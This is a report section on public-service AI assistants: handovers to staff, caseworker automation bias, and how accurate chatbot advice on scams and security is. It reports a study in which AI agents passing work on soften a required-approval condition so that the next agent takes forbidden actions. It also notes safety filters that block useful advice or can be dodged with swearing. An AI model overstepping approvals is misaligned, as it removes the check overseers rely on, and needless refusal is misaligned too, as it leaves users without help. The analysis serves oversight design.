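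Containment is a reasonable measure of workload, but a department shouldn't use it to set a supplier's pay or as evidence that people got help. The satisfaction score of 4.6 out of 5 doesn't settle whether they did, since people who give up halfway are less likely to leave a rating. Bobbi asks for a name, email address and phone number at the start of a chat, so the police forces could use data they already hold to check how many "contained" users rang 101 or 999 about the same problem within a week. That check would miss people who gave up on the police altogether, and the forces would have to contact a sample of users to find them.

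## The handover and the staff who receive it

Even when an assistant passes on the right cases, people get help only if somebody takes on each case and knows enough to act on it. Suppose the warehouse worker has no savings. On Tuesday afternoon she types that her landlord wants her out by Friday and that she has no money left for food, and the assistant correctly decides that a person should handle her case. Whether this helps her depends on what staff do with her case over the next three days.

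### From the assistant to a person

If the assistant says only "I'm passing you to our team", she won't know whether to stay online, when she will hear from someone, or whether anyone has claimed benefits for her. If she assumes help is coming, she may stop looking for it. The assistant should therefore also tell her what to do if nobody has contacted her by a stated time.

The assistant then has to choose where to send the case. In England, the local council deals with homelessness and the Department for Work and Pensions pays Universal Credit, so her message needs two handovers. Software that sends each conversation to a single team might choose the benefits team because the conversation began there, and the council might not hear about her until she had lost her home. One person or team should stay responsible for the whole case until both organisations have taken on their part.

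The case record should reach staff before they speak to the user, so that she doesn't have to explain everything again. GOV.UK One Login, the government's sign-in service, does a simple version of this. Its help page, *Contact GOV.UK One Login*, gives the user a reference code that shows support staff where the problem may be. That is probably enough for a failed login, but an official who has to stop an eviction needs much more information.

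A delivery receipt shows only that the record has reached a queue. The handover is complete when a named person or team accepts the case, and until then the case belongs to the service that sent it. Without this rule, the benefits team may assume that the council is dealing with an eviction when the council has not yet opened the message. If nobody accepts the case in time, the software should send it to someone else.

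The assistant also needs access to the result of a handover. If an official agrees to an early payment and the assistant can't see that decision, it may tell the claimant the next day that she has no claim. The department needs the result too, since it can't count unneeded escalations without knowing which cases turned out to need a person.

### What the record must hold

| Part of the record | Entry for the warehouse worker |
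|---|---|
| Her request, in her own words | "I lost my job on Friday. My landlord wants me out by this Friday and I've got no money left for food." |
| What the assistant did | Saved a draft Universal Credit claim on Tuesday at 15:10 |
| What it did not do | Did not submit the claim, contact the council or mention Jobseeker's Allowance |
| Sources | GOV.UK page on claiming Universal Credit, as it stood on Tuesday; her own statement that she has no savings, which nobody has checked |
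| Reason for escalation | She may become homeless and cannot buy food |
| Deadlines | Friday, to leave the flat; each day without a claim may cost her money |
| What staff must not do yet | Do not contact the landlord until she agrees. Only she can agree. Meanwhile, ask her for a copy of his notice. |

A summary such as "housing query, benefits claim in progress" would be roughly accurate but would omit the hunger and the deadline. It would also suggest that she has already submitted the claim. An official who reads that the assistant only saved a draft can submit it the same day.

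The record should separate what she said, what the software checked and what the model inferred. She may have said she had "no savings", or the model may have inferred it from the fact that she can't buy food, and an official would treat the two differently. The record should also include a safe way to contact her. It should fit on one screen, with the full conversation available separately, and each team should receive only the personal details it needs.

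### How a firm condition becomes a remark

The last row of the table is the easiest to damage when a model shortens the record. The model might write "landlord contact: consent not yet recorded", which still mentions the landlord but omits the instruction not to contact him. A busy official might then ring him and reveal that his tenant has lost her job.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested how often this happens when AI agents pass work to each other. Each task was an office request with one unresolved condition, such as sending a supplier summary outside the company when the required security approval was missing. One model call reviewed the full case, a second wrote a handoff, and a third used that handoff to choose from a fixed list of actions, without seeing the original policy. The main experiment had 1,296 runs with six model configurations. The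 reviewer identified the condition in every run, so any later failure came from the handoff or from how the next agent used it.

The researchers counted a condition as weakened if the handoff turned it into a caveat, put it off or left out essential parts.

| What the handoff does | Condition weakened or lost | Next agent chooses a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the condition unchanged | 0% | 0% |
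| Fits the condition into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeats that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Leaves the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarises the case several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |

In one example, the handoff still mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality, and the next agent asks to send the summary. In a smaller test with 48 runs per version, a light summary weakened the condition in 25% of runs but led to no forbidden actions. A "normal" handoff weakened it in every run, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 54.2% of runs.

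Sun and colleagues then tried to repair 64 damaged handoffs, running each with two executors. Without repair, the executor recognised the condition in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. They restored four pieces of information: that work must stop, what is missing, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. Recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to zero. In a related test, adding only the stop label also removed every forbidden action, while adding only the missing requirement left the rate at 73.4%. In the warehouse worker's record, "do not contact the landlord" is therefore likely to protect her far better than "consent is missing".

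Telling the executor to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged. That damage matters if someone reads the record again. In a benefits case, the council or an appeals officer might open it weeks later without having been told to check for authorisation.

These percentages are a poor guide to what would happen in a real department. The tasks were artificial, and some versions deliberately added deadlines or reassurance. The executor was instructed to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let caveats alone stop it, which makes forbidden actions more likely. Results also varied widely between models. GPT-5.4-mini chose no forbidden actions in the main experiment, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro with reasoning switched on chose one in 58.3% of runs. No people took part, and an official who reads that consent is missing may well stop and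 ask for it. Still, the remedy is easy to apply, because ordinary software can copy the four pieces of information from one record to the next so that no model can reword them.

### A proposed standard for these records

If every supplier designs its own record, a case that moves from a benefits office to a council may lose information because the two systems store it differently. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), who work for the company Brightbeam AI, propose a common format in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*. The draft protocol (version 0.2) defines standard messages for assigning a task, accepting it, handing it over, escalating it and declining to decide it. Software adds each message to a log that nobody can rewrite without detection.

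Two features of the log would be useful to a benefits service. First, an agent that declines to decide produces a different entry from one that has stopped responding, so staff can tell a deliberate escalation from a crash. Second, when an official changes an agent's draft, the log stores the change, the reason, and whether the official only reworded the decision or replaced it. How often officials do each can suggest whether the agent writes badly or decides badly, which a department would fix in different ways.

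The protocol comes with two working implementations, but Shahid and colleagues report no results from services that use it and warn that parts of it will change. They also say they have not fully solved confidentiality. A permanent log of someone's debts and illnesses may conflict with rules on deleting personal data, so they advise storing references to sensitive content instead of the content. The protocol also does not protect against a person who approves something without reading it, since the log can prove when an official pressed "approve" but not that she looked at the case. A department could adopt the list of messages now without committing to the protocol.

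### How long people wait

A good record doesn't help much if nobody opens it before Friday. In the simplest model of a queue, one official handles cases one at a time, cases arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. If ρ is the share of time the official is busy, then:

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × average handling time

The average wait is 4 handling times at a load of 80% (0.8/0.2) and 19 at a load of 95% (0.95/0.05). If a case takes 15 minutes, the wait rises from one hour to four and three-quarters, although the official is handling only 19% more cases. An assistant that escalates many cases unnecessarily could easily add that much work.

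Real teams share a queue, which makes waits much shorter. With ten officials, the same model gives average waits of about 3 minutes at 80% and 25 minutes at 95%, an even steeper increase. The model also assumes that nobody gives up. In practice some people do, which makes the queue appear to work better than it does.

An assistant handles mainly the quick questions, so it may reduce the load on staff by less than managers expect. If it answers half of all contacts and the other half always took longer, staff time may fall by much less than half. A department should base its staffing on the total handling time of the remaining cases.

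### Out of hours, and for people who cannot phone or type

*Contact GOV.UK One Login* offers a digital assistant at all hours and a live chat with staff from 8am to 8pm, Monday to Friday. Staff are therefore available for 60 of the 168 hours in a week, and someone who needs their help after 8pm on Friday has to wait until 8am on Monday.

When no staff are on duty, the assistant should tell the user so before she types out a long explanation. It should take her details, tell her when to expect a reply, and record when she first asked, so that she doesn't lose money because the office was closed. If she is in danger, it should send her straight to a service that is open. In the morning, staff should sort the overnight cases by deadline, not by arrival time, or someone facing eviction that day could wait behind a dozen questions about tax codes. The assistant should also not go ahead with an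 action just because nobody is there to take over, since the reason for escalating the case still applies.

Many services offer a phone call when the assistant can't help, but some people can't take one. A deaf user may have typed because she can't phone, and the boy who contacted the Thames Valley Police assistant could not speak safely. The simplest rule is to continue in the form the user chose, so that someone typing to the assistant can go on typing to a member of staff. Someone who finds typing hard needs a way to speak to staff without completing a chat first.

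The US Department of Veterans Affairs offers several ways to reach its staff. According to its *Contact us* page, veterans who use a teletypewriter can call through a relay operator at any hour, and the main phone line can add an interpreter. But to get an interpreter, the caller has to press 0 and ask a call centre agent, which takes some English. *VA Health Chat app brings care to Veterans* describes a separate app that lets people who have trouble with voice calls reach health staff by text or video, but only from 8am to 4pm on weekdays.

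Others can't use an online assistant at all. Eastern Eye's *What happens when your bank or energy company puts an AI chatbot between you and a human?* (2026) reports an estimate by the charity Citizens Advice that at least 14 million people in the UK face some form of digital exclusion. Among people who had to deal with an essential service without a human adviser, 44% had delays in resolving their problem and 14% gave up. The charity was campaigning for a "right to talk to a human". The research covered services such as banks and energy companies, so the figures don't measure government assistants. But benefits claimants can't switch to another department the way customers can switch banks.

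### Live connections to staff

Neither GOV.UK Chat nor the veterans' chatbot can yet connect anyone to a member of staff. In its pilots, the Government Digital Service found that some people wanted an adviser with access to their personal information. It is working on a way to hand users over to a department's customer support within the same interface, but describes this as a longer-term aim and gives no date. When the veterans' chatbot launched in August 2026, FedScoop reported that the department had promised on its website to add live support from staff later in the year. In October, the contact page still carried a warning that the chatbot "won't connect you with a person".

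The British plan is the harder of the two because GOV.UK Chat covers the whole of government. Each handover has to go to the right department and fit that department's opening hours, records and phone system. The veterans' chatbot serves a single department that already has staffed phone lines. For now, veterans have to work out which line to call, as the Department of Veterans Affairs lists separate ones for benefits, health benefits, education and technical support, with different hours. A reply to a written question can take up to seven business days.

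It is defensible to launch an assistant without a connection to staff if it only gives general information, and a connection to an overloaded team would be little better than none. The assistant still needs to recognise urgent cases. For example, the department runs a 24-hour line for homeless veterans, and a chatbot with no link to staff can show that number first when someone types that he is sleeping in his car.

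### Whether caseworkers catch wrong suggestions

The assistant can still influence a case after handing it to staff, because the record may include a suggested answer. The best evidence on what staff do with such suggestions comes from Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*. They recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. The caseworkers had about four years of experience on average.

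Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules in California, such as whether a client may deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The questions came from a set of 770 based on errors that auditors often find in real cases, and two experts confirmed each correct answer. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question. The researchers varied the share of correct suggestions across ten levels, from 53% to 100%.

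| Chatbot suggestions | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% correct | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% correct | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% correct | 51 | 76% |

Even poor suggestions helped on average. But caseworkers' accuracy barely rose between the last two rows, although the chatbot had become almost perfect. On hard questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions got just 65% right, even though they would have scored 100% by copying the chatbot. The researchers call this the "AI underreliance plateau".

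Thirty-five questions appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers. Without help, caseworkers got 38% of these right. A correct suggestion raised this to 73%, and an incorrect one lowered it by 18 percentage points, or roughly half. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by about two-thirds from the 75% caseworkers achieved alone. On hard questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy from 22% to 68%.

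On easy questions, a correct suggestion added about 10 points and a wrong one took away about 50, so a chatbot would have to be right about 83% of the time (50/60) before it did more good than harm. On hard questions, a correct suggestion added 45 points and a wrong one took away at most 22, so a chatbot that was right only a third of the time would help on average. The 83% is very rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy. The pattern is still a good reason not to show staff suggestions on routine matters they already know.

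The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04), and they followed about 70% of suggestions whether the chatbot was good or bad. Experience made little difference. The suggestions also saved almost no time, since the typical question took 37 seconds with one and 38 without.

Gosciak and colleagues tested the caseworkers under unusual conditions. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, so they couldn't check a doubtful suggestion against a policy manual. The researchers also chose the most helpful correct suggestions and the most plausible wrong ones, which probably exaggerates both effects. The questions were harder than those in daily work, and 37% of participants failed an attention check. The researchers kept these participants in the main results because caseworkers are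 often distracted at work too. The results were similar without them.

The researchers had a real product in mind, a chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers in the city. It answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% when the researchers asked for open-ended answers. They conclude that, as chatbots improve, the bigger problem will be correct advice that staff ignore. This is true for total accuracy, but when the chatbot was nearly perfect, the human check in this experiment added more errors than it removed. A check is worth having only if officials have something the assistant lacks, such as the client's documents, the current manual or the time to ask another question.

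### Automation bias in other work

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. The caseworker experiment measured only commission, since every question came with the right answer among the options. Omission may matter more for public-service assistants, because many of GOV.UK Chat's inaccurate answers left something out. An official who receives a tidy draft claim for Universal Credit sees no sign that the claimant might also qualify for Jobseeker's Allowance.

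The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. If staff software lets people accept a suggestion with one click but requires a written reason, a second screen and a manager's code to change it, more errors will get through.

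*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants first identified something themselves, then saw an AI recommendation and could change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases and cadets in 3.9%. But the cadets were no more likely to accept correct recommendations. Their training differs from the public's in many ways, and the experiment can't show which part of it helped.

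Expertise doesn't remove the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI system. It also describes a 2019 study by Green and Chen, who gave people case files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without a computer-generated risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the gap between racial groups. Both studies predate current language models, but they concern how people react to a suggestion, and a better model wouldn't obviously change that.

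### Who watches the whole system

A caseworker sees one file at a time and can't tell whether the assistant has made the same mistake in 200 others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out the usual three roles for people: approving each decision, watching and stepping in when something looks wrong, or setting goals and reviewing overall results. If a department only has staff approving single cases, nobody is in a position to notice a repeated mistake.

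The German officials whom Schmitz and colleagues interviewed described organisations that are not set up for this. Separate units for data protection, cyber security and accessibility can veto a project, and some teams cut back their plans before involving these units. Only one of the six officials knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI. Outside the digital units, staff had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and tended to see supervising imperfect software as one more burden.

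The researchers recommend moving much of the continuous oversight to the departments that use the agents, with some central control. This makes sense because a benefits officer can recognise a wrong benefits decision that a data protection lawyer would often miss. But it would give the job to the people with the least time for it, and the researchers recognise that the technology may also influence the workers who are supposed to oversee it. Their more practical suggestion is to build separate tools, with technical logs for engineers and a plain account of each case for officials. All six officials had taken an AI course that one of the researchers coordinated, so they probably know more about the subject than most of their colleagues.

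### Remedies

One possible remedy is to show sources, and Gosciak and colleagues suggest quoting policy documents word for word. Earlier research found that citations increase people's trust in an answer, but that helps only if the answer is right. Gosciak's team is still testing whether citations make caseworkers more accurate. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase overreliance, but reduce it when checking an answer is easier than working it out alone. Quoting the exact sentence with its date might make checking easy enough, but linking to a 40-page manual does not. Staff also cannot tell from a genuine quotation that the assistant searched for the wrong benefit.

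General warnings look weaker. Gosciak and colleagues note that there is little evidence that such warnings work, and that they may also put people off correct suggestions. Confidence scores don't help much when people and the model make the same mistakes.

Better evidence supports asking caseworkers for their own view before they see the suggestion. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce overreliance. The experiment with cadets used this order, which may partly explain why so few participants switched to wrong answers, although the task was too different from benefits work to be sure. Deciding first takes time, and people who have committed to a wrong answer may defend it against a correct suggestion. This order therefore suits questions that staff usually get right without help. On unusual cases, where the caseworkers in Los Angeles were right 22% of the time without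 help, it makes more sense to show the suggestion at once, with the rule beside it.

Sampling finds problems that individual staff miss. A second official decides a random selection of cases without seeing the suggestion or the first decision, and the department compares the results. If 5% of accepted suggestions are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But if one claimant in 200 has no fixed address, about three in four such samples will contain none of them, so the department should draw extra cases from small groups like this. Shahid and colleagues give an example of a rule that reviews every case below 70% confidence, spot-checks those up to 85% and skips or samples the rest. They have not tested it, and it depends on the agent's own confidence, which is often high when the agent is wrong. Sampling also comes too late to help the claimants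 whose cases reveal the problem, unless the second official decides before any letter goes out.

Limits on caseload have the least direct evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, notes that earlier findings on time pressure contradict each other, perhaps because its effect depends on the task. In the caseworker experiment, people spent less time on each question as they went on, with or without suggestions. An official with 60 files a day probably checks them less well than one with 30, but nobody seems to have measured this in a benefits office.

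The case for a limit rests more on the arithmetic of queues. Suppose staff are busy 80% of the time, and the department asks them to check each suggestion properly, which makes every case take 20% longer. Staff are then busy 96% of the time, and in the one-official model the average wait rises from one hour to more than seven. Managers would soon notice the queue, and the checking would probably be the first thing cut. A department that wants its staff to catch the assistant's mistakes has to give each of them fewer cases and hire enough people to handle the rest.

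## How accurate AI advice on scams and online security is

People who ask an AI assistant whether a text message from their bank is genuine may act on the answer within minutes, and no official sees it. Public-service assistants will probably get many such questions, because fraudsters often pose as tax offices and benefits agencies. Researchers have mostly tested general models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, rather than the government services that companies build on them. An assistant that answers only from official guidance could be more or less accurate than these models.

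### How HelpBench scores an answer

*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 450 questions about online privacy, safety and security, with 50 questions on each of nine topics. The questions came from Reddit posts written between 2021 and 2024. In one post, a man asks whether an email could be a scam. It claims that his wife owes $1,000 to a company neither of them remembers. The researchers used a language model to reword every post as a message to a chatbot, then corrected its wording by hand. The rewording protected the people who had posted and made it harder for the models to recognise posts from their training data.

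Six researchers, each with more than ten years' experience in the field, wrote a separate scoring guide for every question. Each guide lists facts that a good answer should include and statements it should avoid, each worth up to five points. An answer earns the points for every fact it includes and every one of those statements it leaves out. It can also earn points for delivery, such as putting the most important information first and not giving the user too many tasks. The score is the share of the available points that the answer earns.

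One question came from someone who disposes of sensitive files by moving them into an encrypted vault and then shredding the vault. This method is flawed because moving a file into the vault can leave a recoverable copy outside it. One model's answer described the method as thorough and valid, and earned 24 of the 43 points (56%). Three of those points were for putting its main message first, although that message was wrong.

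In this guide, 18 of the 43 points reward leaving things out, so a blank reply would score 42%. A score of 56% therefore doesn't mean that 56% of an answer is correct. An answer that wrongly called the method secure and never mentioned the flaw, but met every other criterion, would score 65.1%. Meiklejohn and colleagues rate answers below 65% as poor, so their figures may miss some answers that are wrong on the main point.

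### The scores

Each model answered every question five times, which produced 40,500 answers. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked them using the experts' guides. The average score was 82%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest at 87%, and the best models from Anthropic and Google both scored 84%.

| Topic | Average score, all models |
|---|---|
| Scams | 88% |
| Compromised accounts and devices | 83% |
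| Harassment | 82% |
| Misuse or exposure of personal data | 82% |
| Bans and other actions by platforms | 81% |
| Security tools | 81% |
| Lost passwords and account access | 80% |
| Privacy tools | 79% |
| Moderation tools (blocking, reporting, removing content) | 77% |

Scam questions may have scored highest because the same few pieces of advice, such as not paying and contacting the company directly, apply to most scams. Answers about moderation tools depend more on a particular website's current menus and rules.

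The averages include many bad answers. About one answer in seven (14%) scored below 65%, although Meiklejohn and colleagues write that it was roughly one in ten. The share ranged from 7% for GPT-5 to 36% for Qwen 3, an older model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On 7% of the questions, or about 30, all 18 models averaged below 65%. Asking a second chatbot would rarely have helped with those questions, and a department couldn't solve the problem by changing supplier.

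Upgrading to a newer model may not solve the problem either. In most model families, newer versions scored between three points lower and two points higher than older ones. Only Qwen improved substantially, by 16 points.

Omissions were more common than false statements, as they were in the tests of GOV.UK Chat. GPT-5's answers included 85% of the facts the experts wanted and 7% of the statements they wanted to exclude. For example, one user who was locked out of a shopping account mentioned creating four new accounts in half an hour. Most answers did not explain that this looks suspicious to the platform and makes recovery harder.

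### What the bad answers were like

Some of the poor answers gave false reassurance. The models averaged only 53% on the vault question because their answers were positive about the vault but left out the copy of the file outside it. Someone who believes a file is gone may sell a laptop that still contains it.

Other answers recommended far more than the problem required. For a suspected malware infection, one answer recommended getting rid of the device as the safest course. For a user who wanted more privacy in payment apps, another recommended opening an account at a different bank. Throwing away a phone could do more damage than the malware if it is a benefits claimant's only phone and holds her bank app and the login for her claim.

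Some models also guessed at other people's motives without evidence, for example when a user asked why someone had blocked them on social media. One model described a divorce as "contentious" based only on a question about security. A user who accepts such a guess may falsely accuse a relative.

Some answers were also needlessly alarming. Asked a neutral question about a hypothetical case of harassment, most models used emotional language, including "absolutely horrifying and traumatic". One answer called a login "incredibly alarming" without considering that the family might share the account. Fraudsters rely on panic, so an assistant that adds to it helps them. The most dangerous failures involved people whose abuser may be watching them, for whom following even technically correct instructions can lead to violence.

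The researchers object to answers that suggest emailing a platform's vice president or shaming the company on social media, since this would not work if everybody did it. That is true, but the objection is less convincing than some of their others, because a person who has lost her account needs it to work only once. Seven of the eight researchers work for Google, which runs large platforms itself, and a consumer group might have judged this advice more kindly.

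### Limits of the HelpBench results

Google's role also matters for the marking, because Gemini, a Google model, graded answers from several models, including Google's own. GPT-5 still beat every version of Gemini, so any favouritism did not put a Google model first. The experts had marked one answer to each question themselves, and Gemini's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with theirs (1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together). The correlation was higher for facts (0.96) than for delivery (0.78). But a correlation doesn't show whether a grader is consistently too generous. If Gemini had added five percentage points to every score, the correlation would be the same and the 14% would be too low.

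HelpBench's questions were easier to handle than many real ones. They were all in English, shorter than 1,000 characters and free of images, and each contained enough information for a single reply. The benchmark would have excluded a message like "think I've been hacked, help". A good assistant would ask the user what they had noticed, and HelpBench doesn't measure how well a model does that.

### Questions that people put to chatbots

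People may write differently to a chatbot than they do on a forum, where they expect other people to reply. For *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore searched 1.6 million English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. They found 14,727 messages about security and privacy and read 450 of them closely, 50 from each of nine categories.

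A third of the 450 requests were for general knowledge, such as what phishing is (a message that tricks people into giving away passwords or card details). About a fifth came from people having trouble with a service, many of whom wanted help appealing a ban. Another 12% were for help with staying safe, such as checking whether a shopping app was safe, and 7% were for help with attacking or deceiving someone or getting round a restriction. These shares don't show how common each kind of request is overall, because the researchers took the same number from every category.

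Kim and colleagues chose 270 requests to test the quality of advice and put each one to five models ten times. Two language models drafted a checklist for each request, and two researchers edited it. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 then scored every answer from 1 to 10. A score of 7 or more counts as good.

| Model | Average score | Questions averaging 7 or more | Questions with consistent answers |
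|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.67 | 98% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.52 | 94% | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.47 | 91% | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 77% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.71 | 47% | 97.4% |

GPT-5.5's 98% is the share of questions it passed, not the share of its answers that were good. A question passes if its ten answers average at least 7, so one with seven answers scored 9 and three scored 3 would pass. HelpBench counts individual answers, which partly explains why similar models look worse on it. The commercial models in the newer study could also search the web.

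The three models used as graders scored their own answers as well as their competitors'. GPT-5.5 and Gemini each gave their own answers the highest average score. Kim and colleagues averaged the three sets of scores to reduce this bias, but neither Qwen nor Llama was a grader. The small gaps between the top three models therefore mean little, though Llama's gap of nearly two points is probably real.

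Factual mistakes were the most common reason for a very low score. Llama wrongly claimed that Google's office software can delete inactive accounts automatically, and it mistook "dox" (to publish someone's private details) for the antibiotic doxycycline. Other answers lost points because the model helped with a request it should have refused, such as bypassing a school's website filter, so the score does not measure accuracy alone.

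Llama was also the most consistent model, so a user who asked it again would often have got the same poor advice. Better models sometimes gave contradictory answers. For example, two high-scoring answers from Claude differed on whether HTTPS, the encrypted connection that most websites use, guarantees only encryption or also confirms which domain the user has reached. Neither property shows that a website is honest, since a fraudster can set up HTTPS too, but a user who saw both answers might not know what to check.

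Earlier tests used questions that researchers had written or selected. In 2023 Chen and colleagues found that models sometimes endorsed common misconceptions about security. Prakash and colleagues examined 900 ChatGPT answers in 2024 and found that safety filters could interfere with useful advice. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced.

### The two errors in "is this a scam?"

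People ask AI to check possible scams far more often than these samples suggest. According to Digital Trends' *People are asking AI for help to fight scams now*, OpenAI estimates that 24.7 million people ask ChatGPT to check possible scams about 131 million times a week. In News 5 Cleveland's *25 million people are asking ChatGPT this question every week*, OpenAI's lead scams investigator, Jack Stubbs, claims that ChatGPT reliably identifies scams, but the article gives no error rate.

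Measuring how well an assistant recognises scams requires two error rates, the share of scams it calls safe and the share of genuine messages it rejects. If people ask an assistant about 1,000 messages, half of them scams, and it recognises 95% of the scams and 90% of the genuine messages, it will call 25 scams safe and reject 50 genuine messages. If only 100 of the messages were scams, the same assistant would call 5 scams safe and reject 90 genuine messages.

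| Messages | Scams called safe | Genuine messages rejected | "Scam" answers that are right | "Safe" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 scams, 500 genuine | 25 | 50 | 90% | 95% |
| 100 scams, 900 genuine | 5 | 90 | 51% | 99% |

When scams are rarer, almost half of the assistant's warnings are false, even though it is no worse at detecting scams. A department that checks only how many scams its assistant catches would not notice the high share of false warnings.

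The two errors also cost different amounts. A person who believes that a scam is safe may lose her savings, while a person who wrongly distrusts a message from her bank may lose ten minutes on the phone. As with escalation, a simple rule follows from comparing the expected losses. Let p be the chance that the message is a scam, L the expected loss from calling a scam safe, and F the loss from rejecting a genuine message. Warning the user is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)F, which gives:

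warn when p > F / (F + L)

If L is £1,000 and F is £10, the assistant should warn the warehouse worker whenever the chance of a scam is above about 1%. But F can be much larger. Genuine government messages often look like scams because they arrive unexpectedly, set a deadline and ask people to log in. If she loses £400 by ignoring a real text about an appointment for her claim, the threshold rises to 29%.

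An assistant can avoid much of this trade-off if, instead of forcing a verdict, it explains what looks suspicious and tells her to contact the organisation through a phone number or website she already knows. This check takes a few minutes and protects her savings if the message is a scam. Stubbs similarly describes ChatGPT's answers as a personal risk assessment rather than a yes or no. The approach works only if the assistant still gives a definite answer when the evidence is clear, because someone who is told that every message "could be a scam" learns nothing.

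### Measured detection rates

Leading assistants do well on recognisable scams. Squire, in *AI can answer almost anything. But can it spot a scam?*, reports that they caught more than 95% of 840 scam scenarios on average. Squire did the research for F-Secure, which sells scam protection, and the figure does not measure how often the assistants wrongly flag something legitimate as a scam.

AI models can find genuine messages harder to recognise than scams. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, collected 2,742 items, many of them screenshots from people who had asked on Reddit whether something was a scam. Software converted the images to text. OpenAI's o1 recognised 92% of the scams but only 58% of the genuine messages. At those rates, the assistant in the first example above would miss about 40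 scams and fail to recognise about 210 genuine messages.

The o1 model dates from 2024, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the problem has not disappeared. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) reports that Gemini labelled 351 of 1,426 genuine messages (about a quarter) as scams. Another commercial model made only 38 such mistakes, so a department should test the model it plans to use.

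Even expert reviewers needed more information, such as the sender's address, to judge whether 29% of the messages that Topcuoglu and colleagues collected were scams. The o1 model called only 23% of these messages uncertain and gave a firm verdict on the rest. When the researchers asked the much smaller Mistral 7B to argue both sides first, it called nearly everything uncertain, so it recognised 97% of the undecidable messages but only 10% of the scams and 9% of the genuine messages.

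Lu, Butler and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*. They extracted the text of 175,430 exchanges from screenshots of phone messages in Reddit posts and asked four models for a one-word verdict on each. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams. Llama 3.3 missed 6.9% and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of harmless conversations, while a version of Mistral tuned to detect fraud wrongly flagged 60.2%. The service that ran GPT-5 also refused to assess almost 4% of the scams because of "inappropriate content" such as swearing, so a fraudster could escape the check by adding a few swear words.

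The rates of missed scams and false alarms in this test are both uncertain. Lu and colleagues counted every exchange as a scam, although some people may have posted genuine messages because they were unsure. When Topcuoglu and colleagues reviewed 1,270 posts of that kind, they judged only 56% to be clear scams, so GPT-5 may have been right about some of the messages it was counted as missing. The false alarm rates for ordinary messages may be too low, because the harmless conversations were casual chats about everyday topics, which may be easier to tell from scams than real bank alerts are.

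All the models performed worst on scams that begin as a message to a wrong number. An opening message such as "Hi Anna, are we still on for lunch?" contains nothing fraudulent, and the request for money may come weeks later. In the Reddit data, scams that depend on a conversation grew by about 100% a year, compared with 57% for those that depend on a link, though people may also have become more willing to report them.

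A system that follows the whole conversation can do better. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a purpose-built detector that missed 2 of 128 scams and wrongly flagged 4 of 150 harmless conversations. With samples this small, the true rates could plausibly be as high as 5.5% for missed scams and 6.7% for false alarms. All four false alarms were real wrong-number chats that had gone on for a long time. Most of the harmless conversations did not resemble scams, so the false alarm rate could be higher in practice. On another set of conversations, half of the detector's first warnings came at the sixth message or earlier. A general assistant can warn that early only if the user thinks to ask.

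Giving a model the results of a link check can make it worse at recognising scams. When Topcuoglu and colleagues gave models a reputation service's verdict on the links in each message, the share of scams that GPT-4o recognised fell from 88% to 49%, and GPT-4 Turbo's share fell from 83% to 11%. The models may have taken one safe link as proof that the whole message was safe. A clean result is also weak evidence that the link itself is safe. Lu and colleagues looked up 31,288 links from scam messages on VirusTotal, which combines more than 70 antivirus tools. VirusTotal had never analysed 71% of them, and no tool had ever flagged 64% of the rest.

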